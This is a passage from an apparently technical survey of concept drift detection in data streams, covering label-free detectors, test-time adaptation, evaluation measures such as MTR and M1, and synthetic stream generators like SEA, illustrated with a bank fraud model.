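Most label-free detectors compare a window of older inputs with a window of recent ones. The simplest examine one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for instance, compares the share of values below each point in the two windows and takes the largest difference. For two windows of 500 independent examples, a difference of more than about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level. With 50 features, however, testing each one separately would raise two or three false alarms per comparison on average, even in a stable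 stream. It could also miss a change in the relationship between features, such as large payments moving from day to night while an equal number of small payments move from night to day.

D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, examines all the features at once. It labels the examples in its window "old" or "new" by age and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the distribution has not changed, the classifier can do no better than guess. D3 measures the classifier's success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen new example receives a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When it exceeds a threshold such as 0.7, D3 signals drift and discards the old examples. The method's sensitivity depends on the classifier. For example, a linear one would miss the change if payments became more varied but their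 average stayed the same.

IBDD, the Image-Based Drift Detector, treats each window as a greyscale image, with one row per example and one column per feature. It computes the average squared difference between the pixels of an older and a newer image, and signals drift when this difference stays outside its normal range for several windows in a row. This takes little computation even with many features.

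In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2022) monitor how often two models disagree instead of monitoring the features. They train a student model on the same inputs as the model in use, the teacher, but with the teacher's predictions in place of the true labels. While the stream is running, they pass the sequence of disagreements to an ordinary drift detector, treating each disagreement as an error. The student imitates the teacher best on inputs like those in its training data, so a rise in disagreement suggests that the inputs have changed. STUDD therefore tends not to react to changes in features that affect neither model. It also misses the news reader's change of interests, because two fixed models that receive the same articles will disagree as often as before.

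All these methods can raise alarms about harmless changes. Souza and colleagues give the example of a system that observes fish. A test will detect a consistent change in water temperature, even if it is too small to affect how the fish behave. In the bank's case, a new mobile wallet might alter half the features of honest payments without making the model less accurate. A label-free alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to obtain some labels and check whether the model has become less accurate. The bank would need labels from the new concept anyway before it could retrain its model.

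Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, reviewed ten detectors that need no labels. They tested seven on eleven real streams, using common measures of detection quality, and left out the other three because those were too slow or depended on chance. Based on the results, they singled out three detectors, including D3 and IBDD. Detectors that raised more alarms tended to score better.

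Frequent retraining can raise accuracy by itself, as random restarts did on the Electricity dataset, so a detector that raises more alarms may improve accuracy without recognising more drifts. A fairer test would compare each detector with a schedule that retrains the classifier equally often at regular intervals.

### Neural networks that adapt without labels

Test-time adaptation goes further than detection and uses unlabelled inputs to change a neural network while it is in use. One simple form recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. If a camera starts to produce darker images, rescaling can cancel much of the difference. The method relies on each batch of images being typical of the stream. If almost all the images in a batch belong to one class, their average reflects the class as well as the camera, so rescaling removes information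 the network needs.

Other methods adjust some of the network's parameters so that its predictions become more confident. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

which is 0.97 bits for a prediction of 60% against 40% and 0.47 bits for 90% against 10%. Lower entropy often goes with higher accuracy, but nothing in the formula refers to the true label. A network that assigned every image to the same class with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, the best possible value. Over a long stream, small errors can reinforce one another until the network approaches this state, which researchers call collapse.

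*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such methods last on long streams of photographs, built so that the type of corruption, such as noise or blur, changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods, including ones designed to prevent collapse, eventually became less accurate than a network that never adapted. A deliberately simple alternative, which adapts as usual but resets the network to its original parameters every 1,000 steps, matched or beat the earlier methods on every benchmark tested.

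Resetting works here because the original network is still a good starting point. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the drift is close to virtual and the original parameters never become obsolete. After real drift, a reset would bring back the old concept. For the news reader, adapting without labels could only make the model more confident in its wrong answers, and resetting would restore the model that first gave those answers.

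Training on late labels can work better than adapting without labels. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2024) tested image classifiers that received new images immediately and their labels some steps later. In experiments totalling 1,060 GPU-days, more computing power alone did not make up for the delay. Test-time adaptation and other leading methods for learning from the unlabelled images did not beat a model that simply trained on the late labels. Retraining on the labelled examples in memory that most resembled the newest images worked better, and recovered much of the accuracy lost to the delay. This method suits streams in which familiar kinds of input become more or less common, but if the correct labels for those inputs have changed, the labels in memory will be wrong.

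## How can one tell whether a drift detector works?

A bank that installs a drift detector wants an alarm whenever fraud patterns change and no false alarms. If the bank knows when the patterns changed, it can compare those dates with the dates of the alarms. Otherwise, it can retrain its fraud model after every alarm and measure the model's accuracy. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call the first approach supervised evaluation and the second proxy evaluation. Supervised evaluation needs known drift points, which real streams rarely have, so researchers mostly use it on artificial streams. Proxy evaluation works on any labelled stream, but its results depend on the model as well as the detector.

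### Judging a detector by its model's accuracy

*CD-MOA* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) tested six detectors in two ways. The first test simulated a classifier with a constant error rate of 20% and counted the false alarms. The second attached each detector to a naive Bayes classifier on the Electricity and Forest Covertype datasets, and replaced the classifier after every alarm.

| Detector | Examples per false alarm (simulation) | Electricity: alarms | Accuracy | Covertype: alarms | Accuracy |
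|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 3,884,615 | 10 | 78.0% | 117 | 80.1% |
| CUSUM | 59,133 | 28 | 79.2% | 286 | 81.6% |
| ADWIN | 5,315,789 | 88 | 81.0% | 1,151 | 83.2% |
| DDM | 1,905,660 | 143 | 81.2% | 4,634 | 88.0% |
| EDDM | 37,146 | 203 | 84.8% | 2,416 | 86.1% |
| EWMA chart | 375 | 426 | 86.8% | 6,435 | 90.2% |

On both datasets, the detectors rank in the same order by accuracy as by number of alarms. The EWMA chart, which compares a decaying average of recent errors with the long-run error rate, led to the highest accuracy. It was also by far the worst detector in the simulation, with a false alarm about every 375 examples.

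Accuracy alone cannot separate the possible explanations for this pattern. Both datasets contain runs of equal labels, which favour frequent restarts, and this may explain part of it. The way the classifiers restart may also contribute. DDM, EDDM and the EWMA chart have a warning level, so the new classifier starts with stored examples, whereas after an alarm from the other three detectors it starts with none. The three detectors with warnings have the highest accuracies on both datasets. The EWMA chart also beat the random restarts of de Almeida and colleagues on both datasets, so its alarms may have helped.

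Accuracy can also fail to distinguish detectors. Khan and Sadaoui compared detectors by the AUC of the classifier each was paired with, although six of their eight streams had known drift points. With naive Bayes, all six detectors in their window-based group had the same average AUC, 0.55, on streams with abrupt drift, and again on streams with gradual drift. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a classifier that does little better than that will hardly improve however well the detector works.

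The size of the differences between detectors also depended on the classifier. On a stream of network traffic, naive Bayes had an AUC of 0.38 with FTDD, a detector that uses Fisher's exact test, and 0.80 with each of four similar detectors. With a Hoeffding tree, the gap shrank from 0.42 to about 0.07. One cannot tell from either result whether FTDD raised too many alarms, too few, or alarms at the wrong times.

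To check directly whether classifiers are more accurate when drifts are detected better, Komorniczak used an artificial detector that raised alarms at random. By chance, its alarms matched the drifts well in some runs and badly in others. The main experiment used 500 artificial streams, each with 100,000 examples in batches of 200 and between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts. The probability of an alarm after each batch rose with the number of drifts in the stream, from 0.7% to 5%. Komorniczak trained five types of classifier on the first batch, left them unchanged until an alarm, and then rebuilt them.

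Accuracy was most closely related to the share of drifts the detector missed, and was higher when that share was lower. But higher accuracy also tended to go with more frequent false alarms, alarms further from the nearest drift, and a larger mismatch between the numbers of alarms and drifts. These relations were weaker, but the pattern was the same for all five classifiers. Komorniczak concludes that high accuracy mainly indicates few missed drifts and is not a reliable measure of detection quality.

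The relation also varied with the stream. In a further experiment, it almost disappeared for two of seven stream generators, Sine and Agrawal, because their drifts barely lowered accuracy. Longer detection delays were more likely to accompany higher accuracy when drift was gradual or incremental than when it was abrupt, probably because a model rebuilt early in a slow change learns mainly the old concept.

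False alarms do little harm in this experiment because the classifier never learns between alarms, so little is lost when an alarm replaces it. Replacing a model that keeps learning discards more, as in the earlier example of DDM, so false alarms could lower its accuracy more often than they did here. Even so, the experiment shows that accuracy can rise while the alarms get worse, so accuracy should not be the only test of a detector.

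### Which alarms count as correct

When the drift points are known, the evaluator still has to decide which alarms count as correct. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, use an acceptance window that starts at each drift and lasts for a fixed number of examples. They sort alarms into three groups:

- a true detection is the first alarm within a window;
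- a repeated alarm is any later alarm within the same window;
- a false alarm is any alarm outside all windows.

A drift with no alarm in its window is a missed detection. The detection delay is the number of examples between a drift and its true detection.

Suppose a stream drifts abruptly after 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 examples, and a detector raises alarms at 10,200, 10,600, 15,000, 20,400, 31,500 and 40,300. If an alarm must come within 1,000 examples after a drift to count, the alarms at 10,200, 20,400 and 40,300 are true detections, with an average delay of 300 examples. The alarm at 10,600 is a repeat. The alarms at 15,000 and 31,500 are false, and the detector missed the drift at 30,000.

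For gradual drift, the evaluator must also choose where the window ends. Cerqueira and colleagues let it run from the start of the drift until a fixed number of examples after the drift is complete. If a drift takes 1,000 examples and the permitted delay is 1,000, their window lasts for 2,000 examples. A window that measures the delay from the start of the drift ends after 1,000, just as the new concept takes over completely. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) found that error-based detectors raise false alarms when drift is spread over a long stretch, but the interpretation of such a result depends on the window. An alarm late in a slow change is false under a short window but may be a correct detection, or a repeat of one, under a longer window.

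Older measures do without a window. In the scheme of Bifet and colleagues, the first alarm after a drift counts as correct, however late it comes, and all further alarms before the next drift are false. A drift counts as missed only if no alarm comes before the next one. They then calculate three quantities:

- the mean time between false alarms, MTFA;
- the mean time to detection, MTD;
- the missed detection rate, MDR.

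They combine these in the mean time ratio,

MTR = (MTFA/MTD) × (1 − MDR),

where a higher value is better.

In the example, the alarm at 31,500 now counts as correct, so the detector has missed no drifts and its average delay is 600. The false alarms, at 10,600 and 15,000, are 4,400 examples apart, so MTR is 4,400/600, or about 7.3. Without the alarm at 15,000, the detector would have been better but would have had no MTR, because at least two false alarms are needed to measure the time between them.

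Mean time between false alarms (MTFA) can also rank detectors in the wrong order. A detector that raises only two false alarms in 100,000 examples has an MTFA of 100 if they happen to be 100 examples apart. One that raises 20, spread evenly over the same stream, has a better MTFA, about 5,000.

These measures are also hard to compare across streams. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that MTFA and MTD depend heavily on the length of the stream and the spacing of its drifts. A detector that always takes 5,000 examples to react misses every drift if drifts are 2,000 examples apart, but misses none if they are 100,000 apart, with an average delay of 5,000. A delay measured in examples is also hard to interpret unless one knows how much delay the application can tolerate.

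A useless detector that raises alarms at random, with a small fixed probability after each example, has an MTR of about 1 if drifts are far enough apart that it misses none. This is because the average wait for an alarm is the same before and after a drift. Bifet and colleagues simulated an error rate that stayed at 20% for 10,000 examples and then rose by one percentage point every 100 examples. ADWIN had an MTR of about 5,000. The EWMA chart had an MTR of only 1.7, although its alarms had led to the highest accuracy on both real datasets. It reacted faster than ADWIN, after 226 examples rather than 1,063, but raised false alarms nearly as often as it detected the change.

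*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a detector's threshold controls this trade-off between detecting drift quickly and avoiding false alarms. Two detectors at their default settings may therefore perform differently only because their designers preferred different trade-offs.

Streams without drift provide the clearest test of false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes 30 days of monitoring in which the distribution never changed. With batches of fewer than 200 examples, the population stability index, a common industry measure of how far a feature's distribution has moved, raised alarms nearly every day. A Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, reduced the false alarms of three statistical detectors but also their ability to detect real drift. One detector, MMD, had few false alarms mainly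 because it hardly ever raised an alarm, even after a real drift. A low false-alarm count therefore has to be read together with the detection rate.

### One score from three measures

Iovine and colleagues replace the older measures with three that always lie between 0 and 1:

- the true detection rate, TDR, is the number of true detections divided by the number of drifts;
- the false alarm rate, FAR, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of true detections and false alarms together;
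- the normalised delay, D, is the average detection delay divided by the length of the window.

They then multiply them into one score,

M1 = TDR × (1 − FAR) × (1 − D).

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that misses every drift scores 0. Repeated alarms don't count against the detector, since staff already investigating a change would ignore them.

For the six alarms in the example, a window of 1,000 gives TDR = 3/4, FAR = 2/5 and D = 300/1,000. M1 is therefore 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.32. The same alarms get a different M1 with other windows.

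| Window | True | Repeated | False | TDR | FAR | D | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The window should therefore reflect how long the user can afford to wait, and the evaluator should fix it in advance.

M1 also depends on how often the stream drifts. Suppose a detector finds every drift with a normalised delay of 0.3 and raises one false alarm per 10,000 examples. If drifts are 10,000 examples apart, half of its alarms are false and M1 is 0.35. If they are 100,000 apart, ten alarms in eleven are false and M1 falls to 0.06, even though the detector behaves the same way. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this problem by counting false alarms per fixed number of examples.

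### A detector's rank depends on its base learner

Most detectors monitor the errors of a base learner, so the learner affects what they can detect. Iovine and colleagues showed this on Sine Gradual, an artificial stream with gradual drift, by running three detectors with three base learners. The table gives the MTR of each combination.

| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Hoeffding adaptive tree |
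|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

DDM ranks first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree, where it does about as well as a random alarm. The main reason is that its false alarms were 238,456 examples apart on average with naive Bayes but only 1,408 apart with the tree. Testing with only one of these learners would not show that the ranking depends on the learner.

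The choice of measure contributes to the reversal. With naive Bayes, DDM missed about 70% of the drifts and needed an average of 2,689 examples to detect the others, while ADWIN missed about 40% and needed an average of 518. DDM still had the higher MTR because its false alarms were rare, but a bank that mainly wanted to detect new fraud patterns would probably have preferred ADWIN.

Iovine and colleagues respond by having all detectors in their main experiment monitor the errors of the same simple classifier, Sliding Heatmap, which serves only as an observer. It divides the range of each feature into intervals, so the inputs form a grid of cells, and counts the classes in each cell among the latest W examples. For a new example, it predicts the most common class in that example's cell. If the cell is empty, it uses the neighbouring cells, and if those are empty too, it picks a class at random,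 with a fixed seed so that other researchers can reproduce the results exactly.

After an abrupt drift, the observer needs W examples to forget the old concept completely, so Iovine and colleagues also set the acceptance window to W. They tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, using nine versions of the observer that differed in W and in the fineness of the grid. Some datasets came from four artificial generators and the rest from INSECTS, a collection of streams of sensor readings from flying insects.

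No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked first for the share of drifts detected and was among the fastest, but also among the most prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow. SEED, which compares short-term with long-term statistics of the errors, was fast, and its score changed little between versions of the observer, while DDM's varied more. OPTWIN and the EWMA chart made too few detections for some of the comparisons. Detectors generally scored lower on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

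Fixing the observer makes the comparison fairer, since every detector receives the same errors, but it makes the ranking less useful to someone who runs a different model. The bank would not use Sliding Heatmap to detect fraud, and the results on Sine Gradual suggest that a ranking from one learner may not hold for another. Iovine and colleagues accept this limitation and propose studying detectors under controlled conditions first, then bringing back the learner as a separate factor.

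The observer also has weaknesses. A grid with nine features and five intervals per feature has almost two million cells, so a window of a few thousand examples leaves nearly all of them empty. Many predictions may then be guesses, and errors from guessing can hide those caused by drift. Iovine and colleagues chose versions of the grid that kept such guesses rare, but a windowed nearest-neighbour classifier was still more accurate on all eight INSECTS streams. Because the observer discards old examples, its extra errors after a drift also disappear within W examples. W therefore determines both how long a detector has to raise an alarm and how long the evidence lasts, which may favour fast detectors.

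Detector settings probably also influence the ranking. Iovine and colleagues left all detectors at their defaults, which they say likely penalised some of them. Page-Hinkley had a competitive M1 score in their fixed-observer test but was among the worst detectors in the benchmark of Cerqueira and colleagues, which tuned the settings and used a Hoeffding tree. The two studies also differ in their data and measures, so it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement.

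### When a model adapts before the alarm

In 2013, Bifet and colleagues acknowledged that a self-updating classifier's errors are not independent of one another, but considered the effect negligible in practice. Minato and colleagues studied a model whose updates matter a great deal, an adaptive random forest that often recovers before an outside CUSUM monitor raises an alarm.

The earlier formula for CUSUM's delay gives 25/(0.33 − 0.01), or about 78 examples, to detect a jump of 0.33 in the error rate with a threshold λ of 25 and a tolerance δ of 0.01. This assumes that the error rate stays high for all 78 examples. If the forest returns to its normal error rate after 50, the sum has reached only about 50 × 0.32 = 16, which is below the threshold, and it then shrinks by 0.01 per example on average.

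With λ = 50, the monitor would need about 156 examples. It detected none of 100 such drifts with the full forest, and 49 when Minato and colleagues blocked all tree replacements. It missed the other 51 because the existing trees kept learning in their leaves. When the researchers allowed only the first replacement, the monitor detected 18. That replacement removed very little of the excess error but prevented 31 detections, probably because the sum was already close to the threshold in many runs.

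Larger drifts can be harder to detect than moderate ones. With a detection threshold of λ = 25, CUSUM missed every drift with a jump below 0.11, few of those near 0.33, and nearly all of those at 0.50. This is because the sum peaked, on average, at about 5 for a jump of 0.03, about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, and 19 for a jump of 0.50. Beyond a certain size, a larger jump produces less total evidence because the forest recovers much faster.

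A low threshold solves only part of the problem. With λ = 8, the monitor reliably detected jumps above 0.15, but Minato and colleagues found that it raised far too many false alarms once the stream contained some noise. They calculated that a threshold of about 22 would reliably detect jumps between 0.20 and 0.40 with an acceptable number of false alarms. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold met both conditions. Alarms also often came late. In one series of runs with λ = 25, CUSUM raised an alarm more than 95% of the time, but in 88% of runs the forest had already replaced a tree by then.

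Tests on SEA, a popular stream, could not have revealed the problem because its changes are too small. In SEA, the two features that determine the label lie between 0 and 10, and the largest change moves the threshold for their sum from 7 to 9.5. This changes the label of (9.5² − 7²)/200, or about 21%, of examples. In a separate comparison with a Page-Hinkley monitor, misses began to rise only at jumps of about 25%.

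### Which detectors escape this problem

The performance of detectors that accumulate evidence over a long period can depend on the model they monitor. Minato and colleagues tested several on artificial financial series generated by ProteuS, containing 1,080 drifts in total. Page-Hinkley detected 932 of the drifts and EDDM 882 when the model was an ordinary Hoeffding tree, but neither detected any when it was an adaptive random forest.

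ADWIN compares the averages of two parts of a window, so a short burst of errors can be enough to trigger an alarm. With the same forest, it detected 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts, but its success depended on how often it ran its test. By default, River, a widely used Python library for data streams, runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 examples. When the forest's own detectors tested after every example, an ADWIN outside the forest with the default setting missed more than half of the drifts with jumps above 0.35. When both tested after every example, it missed fewer than 5% of the drifts with jumps above 0.30.

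KSWIN, which compares the distributions of two windows, detected every drift in ProteuS, where the classifier makes no errors before a drift and any error is therefore a clear signal. On streams where the classifier makes some errors even without drift, KSWIN raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand examples and detected only 71% of drifts, compared with 93% for CUSUM and 89% for ADWIN.

Minato and colleagues also tested streams from outside the simulator. Three came from Bank Account Fraud (BAF), a dataset of bank account applications, and three from INSECTS. The table gives the F1 score of a Page-Hinkley monitor with each model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of drifts detected), so it is high only if both are high.

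| Stream | Average jump in error | F1, Hoeffding tree | F1, adaptive random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAF, base version | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| BAF, variant I | about 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BAF, variant II | about 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| INSECTS, abrupt | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| INSECTS, gradual | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| INSECTS, incremental and recurring | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The BAF streams do not test error-based drift detection, because drift barely changed the error rate in them. The abrupt INSECTS stream is hardly more informative, because three of its five drifts made the task easier and lowered the error rate. A detector that looks for rising errors cannot detect those three, so if they count as missed, even an ideal one could detect only two of the five.

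The gradual INSECTS stream shows a large difference, but for another reason. The monitor raised 7 alarms with the Hoeffding tree and 86 with the forest, although the stream contains only one drift. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to errors by untrained trees, which the forest had swapped in because of chance fluctuations. ADWIN did little better with the forest, with an F1 of 0.06.

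All the evidence that fast adaptation makes a monitor miss large drifts comes from artificial streams, while on INSECTS the forest caused false alarms. The artificial streams also had abrupt changes or short transitions, and their labels arrived immediately. The INSECTS comparison uses a few fixed recordings, on which Minato and colleagues could not run a test of statistical significance.

### Monitoring a model that updates itself

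If the bank cares only about accuracy, it may not matter that its monitor missed a drift from which the model recovered. But its staff may still need to know about the change, for example to investigate a new type of fraud or compensate customers whose payments the model wrongly blocked. When the model adapts quickly, they cannot take the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing has changed.

The forest's record of tree replacements is a poor substitute for an external drift detector because, although a replacement can be an early sign of drift, many are due to chance.

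A more promising option is to monitor a model that adapts less. Minato and colleagues replaced the adaptive forest with a static one, which has no detectors and never replaces a tree, though its trees still learn. Its errors lasted long enough for Page-Hinkley to detect 913 of the 1,080 ProteuS drifts, compared with none when it monitored the adaptive forest. But the static forest was less accurate after large changes. When the error rate jumped by 50 points, it recovered to about 75% accuracy, while the adaptive forest recovered to about 99%.

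The bank could avoid this loss by running both, with the adaptive forest making the decisions and the static one supplying errors to the monitor. This would be a practical use of the separate observer that Iovine and colleagues introduced for benchmarking. It would take more computing time, and the monitor would still get no information from blocked payments whose labels never arrive.

Minato and colleagues also suggest letting the outside monitor control the updates, but have not tested this. The system would have to slow or postpone learning in the leaves as well as hold back tree replacements until an alarm, because the monitor missed about half of the drifts even with all replacements blocked. The bank would then have to accept more errors after each drift in order to detect it.

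## Can artificial drift stand in for real drift?

Supervised evaluation of a drift detector requires known drift points, so researchers usually create the drift themselves. Some generate the whole stream with a program, and others alter recorded data from a chosen point onwards. Results on these streams are useful in practice only if they also hold for drift that occurred on its own during data collection. This section calls that "natural drift" because "real drift" has a separate technical meaning.

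Artificial streams can also be as long as the evaluator likes. Bifet, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *New Ensemble Methods For Evolving Data Streams*, argued that researchers should test stream algorithms on tens of millions of examples where possible, but the three real datasets they used had only 45,312, 581,012 and 1,000,000. The evaluator can repeat a trial by changing the generator's random seed, which gives a new stream of the same kind. If a detector finds 60% of all drifts of a certain type, an estimate of that share from a recording with five drifts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for an estimate from 1,000 generated drifts.

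### The common generators

Most experiments use a few generators, many of them decades old.

| Generator | Inputs | Label | Usual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | size, shape and colour of an object | whether a logical rule such as "small and red" holds | a new rule |
| SEA | three numbers from 0 to 10 | whether the first two add up to more than a threshold | a new threshold |
| Rotating hyperplane | a point in several dimensions | the side of a flat boundary on which it lies | the boundary turns a little after each example |
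| Moving radial basis functions (RBF) | a point near one of several random centres | the class of that centre | the centres move at a constant speed |
| Agrawal | nine attributes of a loan applicant | the outcome of one of ten fixed rules | another of the ten rules |
| LED | the segments of a digital display, each inverted with a probability of 10% | the digit on display | relevant and irrelevant attributes trade places |

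In the first three generators and in Agrawal, drift changes the labels but not the distribution of the inputs, so these streams cannot test a detector that uses only the inputs. Some generators also have a known maximum accuracy. In LED, for example, the inverted segments limit even the best possible classifier to 74% accuracy, so an evaluator knows how much of a model's error is avoidable.

These generators are still in use. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) includes experiments on Agrawal, SEA and moving centres, and on a recurring stream that cycles through three random decision trees, switching every 5,000 examples.

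To produce gradual drift, Bifet and colleagues mix two streams along a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that recovery analysis uses. The probability that the example at time t comes from the new concept is

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4(t − t_0)/W)),

where t_0 is the midpoint of the drift and W its nominal length. Incremental drift needs a different method, because a mixture of two concepts never produces the intermediate ones. The generator itself has to change, as the hyperplane does when its weights shift after every example.

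The transition lasts longer than its nominal length, W. In *Tutorial 5*, a guide to the MOA software, Gomes and Bifet (2017) centre a drift on example 50,000, set W to 20,000, and write that all examples belong to the new concept once this window ends at 60,000. According to the formula, however, 12% still come from the old concept at that point, and about 2% at 70,000. About 635 examples of the new concept also arrive before the window opens at 40,000. An evaluator who counts alarms as correct only from 40,000 onwards would call an alarm at 39,000 false, although one example in ten already follows the new concept by then.

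Software settings can also produce a nominal drift that leaves the concept unchanged. In Komorniczak's comparison of seven generators, drift hardly affected accuracy on Sine and Agrawal. Komorniczak made these drifts by restarting the generator with a new random seed and otherwise kept the default settings. A new seed gives the hyperplane generator new weights and RBF new centres. In Agrawal, though, the seed determines which applicants appear, while the rule for approving loans is a separate setting. If that rule stayed at its default, the concept never changed, which would explain the steady accuracy on Agrawal.

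### How much SEA tests

*A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification* (Street and Kim, 2001) introduced the SEA stream, which is simple enough that the size of each drift can be calculated exactly.

The first two features are uniform between 0 and 10, so they form a square with an area of 100. For a threshold θ of at most 10, the points whose sum is no more than θ form a triangle in one corner, with an area of θ²/2. They therefore make up θ²/200 of all examples. Moving the threshold from θ_1 to θ_2 changes the labels of a share

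|θ_2² − θ_1²|/200

of the examples. For a move from 8 to 9, this is (81 − 64)/200, or 8.5%.

The usual stream uses the thresholds 9, 8, 7 and 9.5 in that order. The last column of the table shows the error of a model that has learned the old rule perfectly, when noise reverses 10% of the labels.

| Change of threshold | Labels that change | Error of the old rule after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 8 | 8.5% | 16.8% |
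| 8 to 7 | 7.5% | 16.0% |
| 7 to 9.5 | 20.6% | 26.5% |

The same model has an error of 10% before each change, so the three drifts raise its error by 6 to 16.5 percentage points. The last drift is the largest possible between any two of these thresholds. Without noise, the old rule would still be right for at least 79% of examples after any such change. The boundary also keeps its slope, and the third feature never becomes relevant. Doing well on SEA therefore shows that a model can follow small or moderate shifts of one straight line, but not that it can cope with reversed labels or a change in which features matter.

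Descriptions of these streams can make the drifts sound larger than they are. In Gomes and Bifet's example, switching SEA's rules moves the threshold from 7 to 9 and changes 16% of the labels, though they write that such a switch changes the concept drastically. The gradual stream in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* switches from MOA's first SEA rule, with a threshold of 8, to its third, with a threshold of 7. This changes only 7.5% of the labels, over a transition with a nominal length of 10,000 examples.

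Other generators allow larger changes, but critics object that they share two weaknesses with SEA. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, point out that most existing generators use simple functions and draw each example independently of the last. Their own generator, CaDrift, starts from a graph of causes and effects. It computes each feature from its causes, for instance with a small neural network, and adds noise that depends on the previous example:

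N_t = ρN_(t−1) + ε_t.

Here ε_t is new random noise and ρ determines how much of the old noise persists. With ρ = 0.9, noise values ten examples apart still have a correlation of about 0.35. To create drift, CaDrift changes the functions that link causes to effects, or the distributions of features that have no causes in the graph. It can also overwrite a feature in a few examples to imitate a broken sensor.

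Barboza and colleagues report that classifiers became less accurate after most of these changes and then gradually recovered. This confirms that the changes affect a model, as changes in SEA also do, but it does not show that the graphs, the functions or the form of the noise resemble those behind any real stream.

### Inserting drift into recorded data

A semi-synthetic stream adds artificial drift to real data. In an early example, Bifet and colleagues joined the Forest Covertype, Poker-hand and Electricity datasets end to end and treated each as one concept. The drift points are known, but the drift is unrealistic because no deployed model would have to switch from classifying forest cover to classifying poker hands.

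More recent methods alter a single dataset from a chosen moment onwards:

- Permuting the features puts each value in the wrong column, as if a software update had exchanged the amount of a payment with its time. This usually changes both P(X) and P(Y | X).
- Relabelling a class changes P(Y | X) and leaves the inputs alone.
- Dropping some examples of one class changes the class proportions.
- Filtering by value removes examples in which some feature exceeds a limit. This is virtual drift, because the remaining inputs keep their labels.

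Another method uses a feature to define the concepts. For example, an evaluator could sort payments by the customer's age, so that the model receives payments from young customers first and old ones later. If age is one of the model's inputs, P(Y | X) stays the same and the drift is virtual. If the evaluator leaves age out of the inputs, and age affects the risk of fraud, the drift is real. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) describes a related method, in which one numeric feature separates the concepts and a neural network trained on each concept generates as many examples as the evaluator wants.

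### A benchmark with four kinds of inserted drift

Cerqueira and colleagues used permutation, relabelling, dropping and filtering to compare 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets, including Electricity, Forest Covertype and Rialto. Their simulation has four steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset, to remove any natural drift that could confuse the results.
2. Choose a random moment for the drift, between 50% and 80% of the way through the stream.
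3. Transform the examples after that moment. For abrupt drift, transform all of them at once; for gradual drift, let the probability of a transformation rise steadily from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the procedure 50 times for each combination of dataset and drift.

Each detector was tested in 2,800 trials across seven datasets, four types of drift and two speeds. In the main experiment, the detectors monitored either a Hoeffding tree or its inputs, and each dataset had a fixed acceptance window.

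Cerqueira and colleagues also avoided tuning the detectors on the test data. For each dataset, they tried 30 random settings of each detector on the other six, kept the setting with the best average F1, and tested it on the dataset they had left out. The table shows each detector's average rank among the 14 for abrupt drift, with its average F1 in brackets.

| Detector | Filtering | Permutation | Dropping a class | Relabelling |
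|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 (0.24) | 2.7 (0.61) | 3.9 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.37) |
| STEPD | 3.4 (0.26) | 3.7 (0.53) | 4.3 (0.28) | 2.4 (0.33) |
| ADWIN | 4.1 (0.24) | 7.6 (0.27) | 4.1 (0.31) | 7.1 (0.16) |
| ABCD | 8.1 (0.11) | 3.9 (0.51) | 8.0 (0.16) | 3.6 (0.25) |
| ABCD(X) | 12.7 (0.02) | 1.0 (0.98) | 13.1 (0.00) | 13.1 (0.00) |
| Page-Hinkley | 13.1 (0.02) | 12.9 (0.00) | 11.6 (0.06) | 10.1 (0.09) |

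SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent. Much of STEPD's success came from the tuning, whereas SEED did about as well with its default settings. But even the best detectors had low scores on most types of drift. On gradual relabelling, SEED found 59% of the drifts, and more than three-quarters of its alarms were false. GMA had the best average rank for gradual filtering. It found every drift because it raised alarms almost constantly, and only 7% of those alarms were correct.

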